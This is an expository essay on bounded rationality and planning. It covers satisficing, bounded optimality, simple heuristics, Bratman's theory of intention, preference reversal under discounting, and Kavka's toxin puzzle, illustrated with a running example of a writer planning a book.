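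Size alone doesn't make a problem hard, though. Pollock describes a table with 300 blocks and a button for each. An agent has 300 turns, and on each turn it can pay $2 to push a button. A robot arm then tries to remove the matching block, and the agent earns $100 if the arm succeeds. Each block has a 50% chance of being greasy, and the arm lifts a greasy block only one time in ten. Between turns the agent can pay $1 to see which blocks are left.

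The first push of any button has an expected profit of 0.55 × $100 − $2 = $53. A second push has an expected profit of at most $8, because a block that survived the first push must be greasy. So the agent should push each button once and never look. Everyone Pollock asked saw this quickly, but none of the planning programs he surveyed could solve the problem. It has 2^600 states, even leaving out what the agent knows, and people succeed because they ignore almost all of them.

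In other cases the agent can't list all the states. In *Satisficing*, Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022) distinguish intractable problems, which have too many possibilities to work through, from uncertain ones, in which nobody can foresee all the possibilities. For example, the archive might release letters that change what the writer's book is about. Savage deals with some kinds of ignorance by adding states. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils an omelette, he has four states to consider instead of two. But adding states helps only with questions the cook has thought of.

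An agent therefore has to select a small world from a large one before she can apply the theory. Savage couldn't say how, and suspected that it was a matter of judgement and experience. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argues that many later theorists have forgotten how much Savage left to this judgement. On his reading, the axioms apply only after an agent has imagined what she would think in each possible situation and revised her reactions until they are consistent. Savage revised his own answers to the Allais choices in this way when he found they were inconsistent. In a large world, an agent can't finish revising because she can't imagine everything she might learn.

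### Accepting what is good enough

Herbert Simon thought economists should replace the ideal agent with one that has the information and computing power of real organisms. His 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* described such an agent, and the following year he named its method satisficing. The agent sets an aspiration level, the least it will accept, and takes the first option it finds that reaches it. In the simplest version, every outcome has a value of 1 (satisfactory) or 0 (unsatisfactory).

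One of Simon's examples is a man selling his house who regards $15,000 as acceptable. The seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, although both are satisfactory. Simon answers this objection by pointing out that offers often come one at a time, and the seller has to accept or refuse each before he sees the next. When an act could have several outcomes, the agent first decides which outcomes are satisfactory, then looks for an act whose possible outcomes are all satisfactory.

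This procedure is heuristic search with a rule for when to stop. Simon tried it on two chess positions and needed to examine fewer than 100 continuations of each.

An agent's aspiration level may fall when it keeps finding nothing acceptable. An agent can also have a separate level for each thing it cares about. The writer might insist on an advance of at least £10,000 and an editor who will keep her archive chapters, without deciding how many pounds a chapter is worth. She can then choose a contract even if she has no complete ranking of contracts.

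Simon's 1956 paper turned from the agent to its environment. He imagined an animal that needs only food and wanders at random until it sees some. Suppose each step reveals 1,000 new places, and one place in 10,000 has food. The animal has just under a 10% chance of seeing food on each step, but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of going 100 steps without seeing any. If it can survive 100 steps between meals, it has little need for a map or a utility function.

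### Selling the book

The writer's search for a publisher shows how satisficing compares with maximising. Suppose the most any publisher would pay is 1, and each offer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Getting an offer costs her 0.02 in time and postage, and she can't go back to an offer she has refused.

If she has an offer of z, the next one has a 1 − z chance of being better. When it is better, it is better by (1 − z)/2 on average. She should keep searching as long as the expected gain is greater than the cost, so the lowest offer she should accept solves this equation:

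(1 − z)² / 2 = 0.02

The solution is z = 0.8. One offer in five is at least that high, so she needs five on average, which cost her 0.1. The offers she accepts average 0.9, so she is left with 0.8 on average after search costs. This equals the lowest offer she accepts, because at that price she is indifferent between selling and searching again.

| Accepts anything above | Average number of offers | Average price | Net result |
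|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 | 3.3 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.975 | 0.575 |

A satisficer with an aspiration level of 0.7 does almost as well as the maximiser, and one who holds out for 0.95 does much worse. The maximiser also uses a threshold, so the two differ only in where the threshold comes from. The maximiser calculated hers from the range of offers, how likely each one is, and the cost of searching, but Simon's satisficer may know none of these.

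Suppose the market is worse than she thinks, and offers fall between 0 and 0.5. If she insists on 0.8, she will keep paying for offers forever. A satisficer who begins at 0.8 and lowers her level by 0.1 after each refusal will eventually sell.

| Rule | Offers between 0 and 1 | Offers between 0 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Always hold out for 0.8 | 0.80 | Never sells |
| Start at 0.8 and lower by 0.1 each time | 0.74 | 0.24 |
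| Best rule for someone who knows the range | 0.80 | 0.36 |

This fits what Artinger and colleagues conclude from more than 60 years of research. Satisficing usually does worse than optimising when people know all the possibilities and their probabilities, but it can do better than more complex strategies when they don't.

A defender of maximising could say that the writer should have assigned probabilities to both markets and updated them after each offer. She would then also lower her threshold after a run of poor offers and, by her own probabilities, do at least as well on average as with any fixed schedule. But she would need a probability for every kind of market she might face, including ones in which offers get worse each month or a rival's book appears in the spring, so the reply works to the extent that she can list them.

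### Deciding how long to think

That example gave the cost of an offer, but the writer would also have to spend time working out her threshold. She could ask whether another hour of calculation would be worth it. Answering that would take time too, so she could ask whether to bother answering it, and so on. If rationality required her to answer each new question before the previous one, she could never begin.

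Simon's agent avoids part of the difficulty by stopping when it finds an acceptable option, so it needn't estimate the value of further information or the resources needed to get it. But something has to set the aspiration level, and if the agent deliberates about that, the regress starts again.

At some point, then, an agent has to use a method without first showing that it is worth using. Three research programmes have tried to explain what could make one such method better than another.

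Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian's answer, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), is to assess the agent's program instead of its individual choices. A program is bounded optimal if no other program that the same machine can run would achieve more expected utility in the same environment:

l* = the program l that maximises V(l, M, E), among all programs that M can run

- M is the machine, with its particular speed and memory.
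- E is the environment, or a probability distribution over environments.
- V is the expected utility of running program l on machine M in E.

One of their examples is a machine that sorts letters under time pressure. Suppose each letter stays on the belt for two seconds. A quick program reads an address in one second and is right 80% of the time. A careful program is right 95% of the time but takes three seconds, so it never finishes in time. The quick program is therefore better for this machine. On a machine twice as fast, the careful program takes 1.5 seconds and becomes the better choice.

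This stops the regress for the agent, which only has to run the program, not prove that it's the best. But finding the best program may be an even harder problem for the designer, so Russell and Subramanian also define a weaker standard. A program meets it if, on a machine some fixed number of times faster, it would do at least as well as the best program does on the original machine, for all sufficiently hard problems. Designers can then ignore constant-factor differences in speed, as computer scientists usually do when they compare algorithms.

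Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths apply a similar idea to people. In *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), they ask which mental strategy has the best balance between the quality of its results and the cost of using it:

h* = the strategy h that maximises E[utility of the result of h] − E[cost of using h]

The psychologist first describes the problem a person is solving, then proposes which mental operations are available and how much time and effort each takes. From these assumptions, the psychologist derives the best strategy and compares it with what people do. If the two differ, the psychologist revises the assumptions and repeats the process. Lieder and Griffiths don't suppose that people calculate the best strategy, h*, each time they think. Evolution and learning could have given people strategies close to it.

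A simplified version of a calculation by Edward Vul and colleagues (2014) shows that only a little thinking may be worthwhile. Suppose the writer has two possible openings for her book, one of which is better. If, given what she knows, the first opening has probability p of being better, then each reader's reaction she imagines favours it with probability p. Before she begins, p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. She chooses the opening that most of the imagined reactions favour. A right choice is worth 1 and a wrong one 0.

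| Imagined reactions | Chance of choosing the better opening | Net value if each costs 0.02 | Net value if each costs 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.647 | 0.657 |
| 3 | 0.700 | 0.640 | 0.670 |
| 5 | 0.714 | 0.614 | 0.664 |
| Unlimited | 0.750 | – | – |

She should imagine one reaction and act on it if imagining each reaction takes the larger amount of effort, and imagine three if it takes the smaller amount. An observer who ignored that effort would see her choose the worse opening a third of the time and might call her careless.

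The weakness of this approach is that a theorist can make many mistakes look rational by choosing suitable costs. Decision theory has the same problem, because theorists can choose how to describe outcomes. An explanation based on costs is more convincing if a psychologist measures them in one task and uses them to predict behaviour in another.

### Simple rules that predict well

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argue that ignoring information can make an agent more accurate, so they do not treat simple rules as a compromise between accuracy and effort. They judge a rule by whether it suits its environment, which they call ecological rationality. Artinger and colleagues describe the method as finding out which strategies people use and comparing them with rival strategies on a measure such as profit or correct predictions.

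One of these rules is Take The Best. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person using it considers one cue at a time, starting with the most reliable. If exactly one of the cities is a national capital, she chooses that one and stops. If the cue doesn't distinguish them, she goes on to the next, such as whether each city has a team in the top football league.

In 1999, Jean Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Daniel Goldstein tested this rule against multiple regression, a standard statistical method that weighs all the cues together. They used 20 real data sets on subjects such as house prices and school drop-out rates. Each method learned from half the cases in a set and then made predictions about the other half.

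| | Cues used on average | Correct on the cases it learned from | Correct on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take The Best | 2.4 | 75% | 71% |
| Multiple regression | 7.7 | 77% | 68% |

Regression fitted the old cases better because it also fitted chance patterns in them. With few cases to learn from, its weights partly reflected those patterns, which made its predictions worse. Take The Best has no weights to estimate, so it had less room for this kind of error.

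The result shows that a simple rule can beat a particular complex one, but it doesn't show that ignoring information is the best policy. In 2018 Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love showed that rules like Take The Best behave like Bayesian models with extremely strong prior assumptions. Models with more moderate assumptions, which used all the cues but gave some less influence, usually predicted best. So a maximiser with well-chosen assumptions could often beat the simple rule. But the writer who has sold one book and wants to guess which of two publishers will pay more has hardly any data for choosing those assumptions, so the simple rule may be her best option.

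### Improving a master plan

Pollock argues that an agent often has to choose between plans rather than single acts, because acts can depend on one another. Suppose an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a truck with a one-ton limit. The agent could carry both at once and risk damaging the truck's springs, or make two trips. If the agent compares only single trips, carrying both at once may look best. Taking the gold alone makes sense only as part of a plan that includes a second trip for the silver.

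Pollock thinks an agent can't choose between plans by calculating the expected utility of each and picking the highest, because plans differ in scope. Suppose the writer can work on her book on Saturdays (a value of 8) or Sundays (10), but not both. She could also join a choir on Wednesdays (5).

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| Write on Saturdays | 8 |
| Write on Sundays | 10 |
| Write on Saturdays and join the choir | 13 |
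| Write on Sundays and join the choir | 15 |

If a rational plan must have a higher value than all its rivals, there may be no rational plan, because an agent can nearly always extend a rival by adding something good. For example, an agent might prefer a plan for Sundays to a plan for Saturdays, but prefer the Saturday plan if it includes the choir. Adding the choir to the Sunday plan makes that plan better again, until someone adds an evening class to the Saturday plan.

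If we ruled out combinations of unrelated aims, we would also rule out the two trips with the gold and silver. In principle, an agent could avoid the problem by comparing only plans that cover the rest of its life, since nobody could extend them. Savage's idea of choosing a whole policy as a single act works this way, but real agents can't construct such plans.

Pollock's solution is to assess a new plan by what it adds to the plans the agent already has. He calls their combination the master plan. It covers only the situations that the agent has planned for. If M is the master plan and C is a change to it, the value of the change is:

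MEV(C, M) = EV(M with the change C) − EV(M)

An agent may rationally make a change if it raises the total value of her plans. Suppose a writer's present plans are worth 40, and she considers taking on freelance work on Fridays. The work is worth 6 on its own, but it would tire her and reduce the value of her weekend writing by 9, lowering the total to 37. If she also moved her writing to weekday mornings, the total might be 44, so she should make the two changes together.

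To keep planning manageable, the agent assumes that a new plan won't affect its other plans unless it finds a reason to think otherwise. Pollock says that without this assumption, he would have to replan his life to make a sandwich. The agent then looks for conflicts and tries to repair them.

Pollock distinguishes his proposal from satisficing. A satisficer who has found an acceptable plan is content with it, whereas Pollock's agent replaces a good plan whenever it discovers a better one. Its planning is never complete, so when it is time to act, it follows the best plan it has found so far.

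Pollock's argument against ranking plans is convincing when the plans cover different things. But if we hold the writer's other plans fixed, Sundays are better than Saturdays with or without the choir. Pollock's own formula makes this kind of comparison, so he gives up the search for the best plan but still uses expected utility to judge whether one plan improves on another.

The proposal also gives little guidance on which changes to look for. The writer might spend years making small improvements to a schedule built around her job and never consider leaving the job. His principle allows a change that large, but she has to think of it first.

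### Coherence relative to a goal

If nobody can plan for everything, perhaps nobody needs consistent preferences about everything either. Kim's *The Locality and Globality of Instrumental Rationality* starts from experiments in which people seem to form their preferences as they answer the question. In one, students chose between job A, with a salary of $31,500 and 15 days' holiday, and job B, with $36,500 and 5 days. Most preferred B. Later, the experimenters asked what salary would make a job with 5 days' holiday as good as A. Most gave a figure above $36,500, which implies that they preferred A to B.

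Kim argues that rationality can't require coherence across every possible decision, because that would involve comparing outcomes too detailed for anyone to grasp. Even requiring coherence about everything relevant to one decision would be too demanding, since almost anything could be relevant to how someone spends a weekend. He therefore limits the basic requirement to the decision at hand. The agent adopts a goal that determines which values matter and how to weigh them, and her preferences have to be coherent with one another and with that goal.

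Suppose the writer's goal for the next three months is to finish as many chapters as possible while still paying her rent. Her tastes in food and opera don't matter. If two schedules both cover the rent, she has to prefer the one that produces more chapters to be rational relative to this goal. Next year she may have a different goal and weigh money and writing differently.

This seems too permissive. Kim imagines Steve, who is offered two bets with the same expected winnings, one of which guarantees that he will be flogged. If Steve's only goal is money, his indifference between the bets is locally coherent. Kim replies that Steve can also deliberate about which goal to adopt. A goal that included avoiding pain would never leave him worse off by his own standards, so his choice of goal is irrational even though his choice of bet fits it. Similarly, the students' preferences might be coherent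 within each question while their overall strategy for judging jobs is not.

The reply works for Steve because one goal is better in every respect. It helps less if one bet could bring enormous wealth and the other lasting euphoria. Kim leaves open which goal is best in that case. To decide, Steve would need a way to compare wealth with euphoria that is independent of both goals. Having one would bring back part of the wider ranking, but without one, local coherence allows him to choose either.

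Deliberating about goals could also lead to deliberating about how to choose between goals. Kim doubts that rationality requires anyone to continue this process. He adds that some goals would support their own adoption. For example, if Steve uses his goal of being a good son to decide which goals to have, he will choose to be a good son.

Money pumps give people a practical reason to keep their decisions coherent. Kim cites experiments in which people stopped reversing their preferences when others could profit from the reversals through repeated trades. But this reason applies only to decisions that someone could link. The writer has good reason to give two literary agents consistent instructions, but much less reason to check that her taste in publishers fits her taste in holidays.

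### A cost or a different standard?

One could accept nearly all of this and still say that the agent should maximise expected utility, as long as the calculation includes the time and effort spent thinking. That correctly describes the writer who knows the range of offers. She accepts 0.8 instead of waiting for something close to 1 because of the 0.02 cost, and she is still maximising expected utility.

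The description is less accurate when the effort lies in working out what her own evidence implies. Suppose she answers publishers' emails only on Fridays, and no other habit would serve her better overall. One Tuesday, the messages in her inbox imply that a publisher will withdraw an excellent offer that night, but she would have to spend an hour reading old ones to work this out. An ideal maximiser with the same evidence would answer at once. The writer waits until Friday and loses the offer. She has made a mistake if rationality applies to single acts, but not if it applies to the program she follows. Bounded optimality still maximises something, but it applies that standard to the agent's program instead of to each act.

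Kim thinks the ideal standard doesn't apply to people at all. He says applying it to them is like requiring someone who can't hear high-pitched alarms to rank them consistently by how much they would startle a dog. His view goes too far for small problems. In the publishing example, the rule that lowered its threshold earned 0.74, while someone who knew the range could have earned 0.80. The difference is a useful measure of how much not knowing the range reduced the payoff. In a large world, the standard can't be used this way because no one can calculate the ideal result either.

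Binmore gives a further reason to think the standard changes. If the writer had examined every possible piece of news in advance, it would be irrational for her to respond to any of it by revising her opinions in a way she hadn't planned. But if a publisher she had barely thought about makes an offer, she may reasonably rethink the whole matter and change her mind about which outcomes are likely. Consistency with her earlier plans matters less when she made them without considering the possibility that has now come true.

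When the agent can list the possibilities and someone can work out what thinking about them is worth, the agent's limits therefore seem to add only the time and effort of thinking to what must be weighed. In other cases, they change what we can reasonably criticise. If a friend tells the writer about a publisher she had never heard of, she now has a way to improve her plan. It doesn't follow that her old plan was irrational, unless a search she had good reason to make would have found the publisher.

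## Why make plans, and when should one keep to them?

A writer who can't work out the best year in advance could decide each morning what to do, based on what she wants and believes that day. The philosopher Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, gives two reasons why people form intentions for the future instead of waiting until they have to act. First, deliberation takes time, and people often have little time when they need to act. Second, people need to coordinate their own actions from day to day, as well as with other people. For example, the writer's manager needs to know in April whether she will be away in June.

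### What a plan does for a limited agent

Bratman developed his planning theory of intention in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He thinks an intention for the future is a distinct state of mind, not a combination of desires and beliefs. Tenenbaum, however, argues that a theory of rational action can do without such intentions.

On Bratman's theory, intentions usually belong to plans, and plans are usually partial. Suppose the writer decides in March to spend a Thursday in June at the town archive. She hasn't decided how to travel or which letters to read first, and she doesn't need to yet. But she will have to decide how to travel before the day comes, so train timetables are now relevant to her in a way they weren't in February.

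Her plans also rule options out. Bratman's example is his own plan to fly home from a conference on Sunday evening. An afternoon limousine would get him to the airport, but he has arranged to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he doesn't consider it. He compares a taxi with a bus, weighing speed and convenience against cost. His desires and beliefs still determine which is better among the options his earlier plans leave open.

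Finally, people tend not to reopen a question they have settled. If the writer asked herself every evening whether to go to the archive, deciding in March would have saved her no thought, and the archivist would have little reason to get the letters ready.

### Two equally good trains

Suppose two trains go to the archive, one along the coast and one inland. They cost the same and arrive at the same time, and the writer is indifferent between them. Expected utility theory permits her to take either, and to change her mind every day until Thursday, since swapping one best option for another never lowers expected utility. But if she wants to have breakfast with a friend who lives by a station on the coast line, she needs some basis for expecting to take that train, and she can get it from an intention but not from her preferences.

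A decision theorist could say that she should just pick a train, arrange the breakfast, and count the breakfast among the outcomes from then on. That is good advice, but picking a train and then treating the matter as closed is very close to what Bratman means by forming an intention.

More is at stake when neither option is better but they aren't equally good either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) uses John Broome's example of Abraham, whom God tells to sacrifice his son Isaac. Suppose that obeying God and saving Isaac are such different values that Abraham can't rank them. He could reasonably set out for the mountain and then reasonably turn back at its foot. But turning back there is worse than never having set out, because he has already damaged his son's trust. Two reasonable decisions would together give him a worse result than one he could have had.

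If Abraham had treated his first decision as settled, he would have avoided that result, but he would have killed his son. He would also have kept climbing if he had followed Thornley's policy of never choosing anything worse than an option one has already turned down. Sticking to a decision can prevent a waste of effort or trust, but the decision may still have been terrible.

### When to think again

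Bratman sorts new information by how it bears on an intention. If the writer hears that the archive has burned down, she has to reconsider, because she can't rationally intend to do what she believes is impossible. She doesn't need to reconsider if she hears that the archive holds more letters than she thought. Many cases are less clear. For example, Bratman imagines choosing the theatre over a piano concert and then finding that the tickets cost more than he expected, or that a string quartet is playing nearby.

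Donald Davidson compared an intention to an interim report, a judgement about what to do given what one knows so far. This suggests that the theatregoer has no reason to stick to his decision once his view of the situation has changed. Bratman thinks the comparison overlooks the time and effort that reconsidering takes. Suppose the writer has planned to arrange her book by date, and a newly published memoir convinces her that arranging it by family might be slightly better. She has already booked archive visits and promised her editor chapters in the old order, so rethinking the plan would take three days. The new arrangement would save her two days of rewriting. If she reconsidered, it would be reasonable for her to change the plan, but she would end up a day worse off than if she had never reconsidered.

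People rarely calculate whether reconsidering a plan is worth the time, because the calculation also takes time. Bratman thinks they mostly rely on habits, and he judges a habit by how well it serves a person's rational desires in the long run. Suppose ten pieces of news reach the writer in a year, and each would take two days to think through. Two call for changes that would save 12 days each, and the rest call for no change.

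| Habit | Days saved by new plans | Days spent reconsidering | Net days saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsider every time | 24 | 20 | 4 |
| Never reconsider | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reconsider only when the news affects her deadline (three times, including both that matter) | 24 | 6 | 18 |

The last habit is the best of these, although it makes her lose two days to a false alarm. If it makes her miss a useful change next year, Bratman would still say she was reasonable not to reconsider.

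A person's habits also affect whether others can rely on her and whether she can rely on herself. A friend will go further out of his way for lunch with someone who rarely cancels. Bratman's example of a long project is writing a book. An author who knows she won't treat every discouragement as an excuse to stop can more easily justify the early sacrifices.

This defence of habits faces an objection that J. J. C. Smart made to rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules with the best consequences. Smart argued that if good consequences are the only reason for a rule, it is "superstitious rule-worship" to follow it when breaking it would clearly have better consequences. Similarly, the writer might see that she would do much better to abandon her plan, even though a generally good habit would keep her to it. Bratman replies that the habit no longer applies once this is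 obvious to her. She then has to reconsider, unless she has a special reason to distrust her judgement. In *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, his review of Bratman's later essays, Millgram explains that Bratman came to want a further answer and looked for one in the value of governing one's own life.

The exception for distrust is important. At midnight after a bad day's work, the writer may feel sure that her book is worthless, but she has good reason not to trust that judgement until morning.

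### Is a plan just a strategy?

A plan resembles what game theorists call a strategy, a set of instructions for every situation in which an agent might have to choose. Roy (2005), in *What does Game Theory have to do with Plans?*, argues that plans and strategies serve the same purpose for an ideal agent, one with unlimited computing power and a complete ranking of outcomes. Such an agent has no reason to leave a plan partial, since working out the details takes it no effort. It needs no filter for later deliberation, because it won't deliberate later, and it has nothing to reconsider, because it decided at the start how to respond to every possible piece of news.

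A strategy includes some instructions that the agent will never use. For example, a strategy that has the writer stay at home on Thursday still specifies which letters she would read first if she went to the archive. Van Hees and Roy (2007) remove these instructions in *Intentions, Decisions and Rationality* and call what remains a plan of action, which has the same expected value as the full strategy.

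Their model represents an agent's intentions as a set of outcomes she intends to bring about, such as having read the letters, and a set of actions she intends to take, such as catching the coast train. She must be able to achieve all the outcomes together and carry out all the actions together, and the actions must guarantee the outcomes. If she also never prefers a plan with lower expected value to one with higher, her intentions pick out exactly one best plan, even when several tie for the highest expected value. Intentions therefore have some use even for an ideal agent, since they can settle which of the two trains she takes.

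Requiring a guarantee is too strong for most human projects. Van Hees and Roy accept that in their model one can intend to buy a lottery ticket but not to win the lottery, which sounds right. But in the model, a writer with a 50% chance of finishing her book by working in the evenings couldn't intend to finish it either, and people do intend such things.

Roy's *Commitment-Based Decision Making for Bounded Agents* uses a weaker condition to model how plans help agents with limited computing power. In one step, which Roy calls cleaning, the agent discards every option that gives her less than a chosen probability of achieving her intention. In another, called clustering, she groups options that are likely to achieve it in the same way.

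Suppose the writer intends to have a full draft by December and has eleven ideas for a free fortnight in August:

| Options | Chance of a draft by December |
|---|---|
| Rent a cottage to write in (three villages, early or late August) | 0.85 each |
| Write at home (mornings or evenings) | 0.80 each |
| Take temporary work | 0.50 |
| Tour Italy | 0.40 |
| Redecorate the kitchen | 0.30 |

If she requires a probability of at least 0.75, cleaning leaves the first eight options. Clustering reduces these to two, a cottage and a home. She can compare the two by expected utility and choose a village later.

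Cleaning may remove gambles that the continuity axiom requires, in which case the usual representation theorem no longer applies. Roy recovers the theorem only for the special case in which every discarded option has an equally good one among those that remain. He considers keeping the discarded options and ranking them all last, but the agent would then still have to deal with the full set, which cleaning is meant to avoid.

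Roy also raises a serious objection to his own approach. An agent seems to need a list of all her options before she can discard any, and making that list was the task she couldn't manage. He suggests that the filtering may happen without her awareness. This fits ordinary experience, since redecorating doesn't occur to a writer who is intent on her draft, so she doesn't have to reject it.

A filter can also be bad. Someone who always narrows her choices to two will sometimes maximise expected utility over two poor options. Roy suggests comparing filters by how good the best remaining option is. Rechenauer (2000), in *Intentions and the Shaping of One's Decision Problems*, thinks that some ways intentions shape a decision problem are compatible with orthodox decision theory and that others seem to depart from it. Roy's limited agent is mostly orthodox because she still maximises expected utility,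 though only after her plans have made the problem small enough.

Designers of artificial agents have used the same idea. *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (Bratman, Israel and Pollack, 1988) describes an architecture in which an agent's existing plans limit how much further reasoning it has to do. *Planning Agents* places it among the "BDI" architectures, named after beliefs, desires and intentions, and identifies PRS, a 1987 system, as the first to be implemented.

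### How preferences reverse

The writer has so far had reason to reconsider her plan only when she learned something new. But a plan can fail even when the planner learns nothing new, because people's preferences change as a reward gets closer. The Stanford entry describes someone who always intends to save for retirement but, whenever a contribution is due, prefers to spend the money on one more small luxury.

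Psychologists explain such cases by how people discount future rewards, that is, give them less weight the further away they are. Suppose the value of a reward is:

value = amount ÷ (1 + delay in days)

On day 12 the writer can send her editor a finished chapter, which is worth 100 to her. To finish it, she has to work on the evening of day 10, when a friend is giving a party worth 50.

| Seen from | Chapter on day 12 | Party on day 10 |
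|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 100 ÷ 13 = 7.7 | 50 ÷ 11 = 4.5 |
| Day 5 | 100 ÷ 8 = 12.5 | 50 ÷ 6 = 8.3 |
| Day 9 | 100 ÷ 4 = 25 | 50 ÷ 2 = 25 |
| Day 10 | 100 ÷ 3 = 33 | 50 ÷ 1 = 50 |

She prefers the chapter until day 9, when she values the two equally, and on day 10 she prefers the party. She hasn't learned anything new about either of them. On day 0, waiting two extra days for the chapter makes little difference to her because both rewards are far off. By day 10, the same wait makes a large difference because she can have the party immediately.

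This reversal occurs because, in the formula above, an extra day matters more the sooner it comes. Impatience alone wouldn't produce it. If each day of delay reduced the value of a reward by 20%, the chapter would be worth 1.28 times as much as the party on every day up to and including day 10, so she would never switch to the party. A more impatient person, for whom each day took off 40%, would prefer the party from the start and wouldn't change her mind either.

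### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Suppose that on day 0 the writer can also book a hotel room out of town for days 10 to 12. If she books it, she will miss the party and finish the chapter, but the cost reduces the value of the result from 100 to 90.

```
Day 0 --+-- Book the room --------------------> 90 on day 12
        |
        +-- Don't book --> Day 10 --+-- Party --> 50 on day 10
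                                    |
                                    +-- Work ---> 100 on day 12
```

A naive chooser makes the plan that looks best now and assumes she will follow it. On day 0 she plans to work at home, so she doesn't book the room. On day 10 she prefers the party and goes.

A sophisticated chooser predicts what she will prefer later and takes it as given. She reasons backwards, like the candidate facing the dean's offers. If she doesn't book the hotel room, she will go to the party, so she can't count on working at home. On day 0 she is therefore choosing between the hotel, worth 90 ÷ 13 ≈ 6.9, and the party, worth 4.5. She books the room, and would do so at any price that left her with more than about 59 on day 12.

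Ulysses is the traditional example. He wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song drew sailors to their deaths, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. Tying oneself down this way works only against a temptation one can foresee. A writer who didn't know on day 0 about the party would have had no reason to pay for a hotel. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations* (2026) uses the Ulysses story to motivate a model of decision trees that grow over time in ways nobody can fully describe in advance.

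A resolute chooser, as the philosopher Edward McClennen describes her, adopts the plan that is best at the start and then carries it out because it was her plan. She doesn't book the room, and on day 10 she works at home.

| | What she gets | Value seen from day 0 | Value seen from day 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 50 on day 10 | 4.5 | 50 |
| Sophisticated | 90 on day 12 | 6.9 | 30 |
| Resolute | 100 on day 12 | 7.7 | 33 |

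The resolute chooser does best by her preferences on day 0 and avoids paying for the hotel, but the naive chooser does best by her preferences on day 10.

### Whose preferences count on day 10?

The strongest objection to resolute choice starts from that last column. When the resolute writer stays at her desk on day 10, she acts against what she now wants to satisfy a preference she used to have. Instrumental rationality is supposed to serve an agent's ends, and it isn't obvious why it should serve ends she no longer has. Someone who decided at twenty never to have children isn't irrational if she wants them at thirty-five and has them. Hinchman (2017) asks why a past intention should make it rational to act in a way one would reject on deliberating again. It seems that what is rational should depend on one's perspective at the time of acting.

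McClennen replies that a person's earlier and later selves have a coordination problem, and do better if they can solve it. If the writer faces ten such deadlines, resolute choice gets her ten chapters worth a total of 1,000. Using hotels reduces the total to 900, and going to the ten parties instead gets her only 500. This is a good reason to want to be resolute. But on the evening of day 10 she could accept this and still ask why she should stay in tonight, which is Smart's objection to rule-worship again.

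As part of his own solution, Hinchman argues that someone who commits herself to a course of action expects her later self to be "swept along" by the story she is living out. This may describe how people carry out their intentions without reconsidering them. It is less convincing as a justification for doing so, because a person can also be swept along by a story she would do better to abandon.

Bratman later took a position between the sophisticated and resolute views. Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman thought resolution left people unable to respond to a new evaluation of their options, while sophistication couldn't account for cases in which people should keep to an intention despite such an evaluation. His "no-regret" view also considers the attitude a person will have when the plan is over. Roughly, the writer should stay at her desk if she will later be glad that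 she did and would regret having gone to the party. This weakens the objection considerably, because she can now appeal to a preference she will have as well as the one she has lost.

The answer can depend on when one asks about regret. The Stanford entry describes Massimo, who can have a long massage soon or a shorter one later, and who cares more about future pleasures than past ones. If he takes the long one, for a while afterwards he will wish he still had the short one to look forward to. Bratman needs a reason to go by how people feel at the end of a plan rather than during such a period. He has one in the writer's case, because her preference for the party is brief and she has the opposite preference before and after. If she had lost interest in the book for good, neither her original plan nor any future regret would give her a reason to stay in.

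### The toxin puzzle

Everything the writer gains by keeping to her plan comes from carrying it out. Kavka (1983), in *The Toxin Puzzle*, imagines a case in which all the gain comes from having the intention. A billionaire shows you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will check whether you have that intention. You don't have to drink the toxin to get the money, and you are free to change your mind after you are paid.

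| | Drink in the afternoon | Don't drink |
|---|---|---|
| Intended to at midnight | $1 million and a day's illness | $1 million |
| Didn't intend to | A day's illness | Nothing |

The money is hard to win because by the afternoon you will already have the million or not, and drinking can't change that. Either way, you are better off not drinking. You know this now, so you expect not to drink, and someone who plans to change her mind after midnight doesn't intend to drink. Becoming a millionaire would be worth a day's illness, but that gives you no reason to drink, because whether you get the money is settled before you drink.

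You could bind yourself in advance, as Ulysses did. For example, you could sign a contract to give all your money to a political party you hate if you don't drink the toxin. Kavka's billionaire forbids this, along with hiring a hypnotist to implant the intention and arranging to forget the relevant facts. A promise to yourself would help only if you never released yourself from such promises.

Kavka concludes that people can't form intentions at will. If an intention were a command you give yourself, you could just give it at midnight. He thinks intentions are dispositions to act that depend on reasons for acting, much as beliefs depend on evidence. The million dollars gives you a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it. In ordinary life, reasons to intend an act are usually also reasons to do it. The writer's reasons for intending to visit the archive are her reasons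 for visiting it. (Whether forming an intention can itself create a reason to act is a separate question.) Kavka had already found the same difference in nuclear deterrence. A government may have a strong reason to intend to retaliate, because the intention could prevent an attack, but no good reason to retaliate once an attack has happened.

An ordinary decision tree leaves out intentions, so van Hees and Roy had to extend it to represent the puzzle. They begin with a simpler case of Bratman's in which an intention makes a difference. One pilot bombs a school to terrorise the enemy by killing children. Another bombs a munitions factory, knowing that the explosion will destroy the school next door. If the tree contains only "bomb" and "don't bomb", the pilots have the same plan. Van Hees and Roy add a branch on which the school is empty. On that branch the second pilot would still drop his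 bombs and the first wouldn't, so the model can assign them different outcomes, such as a war crimes trial for the first.

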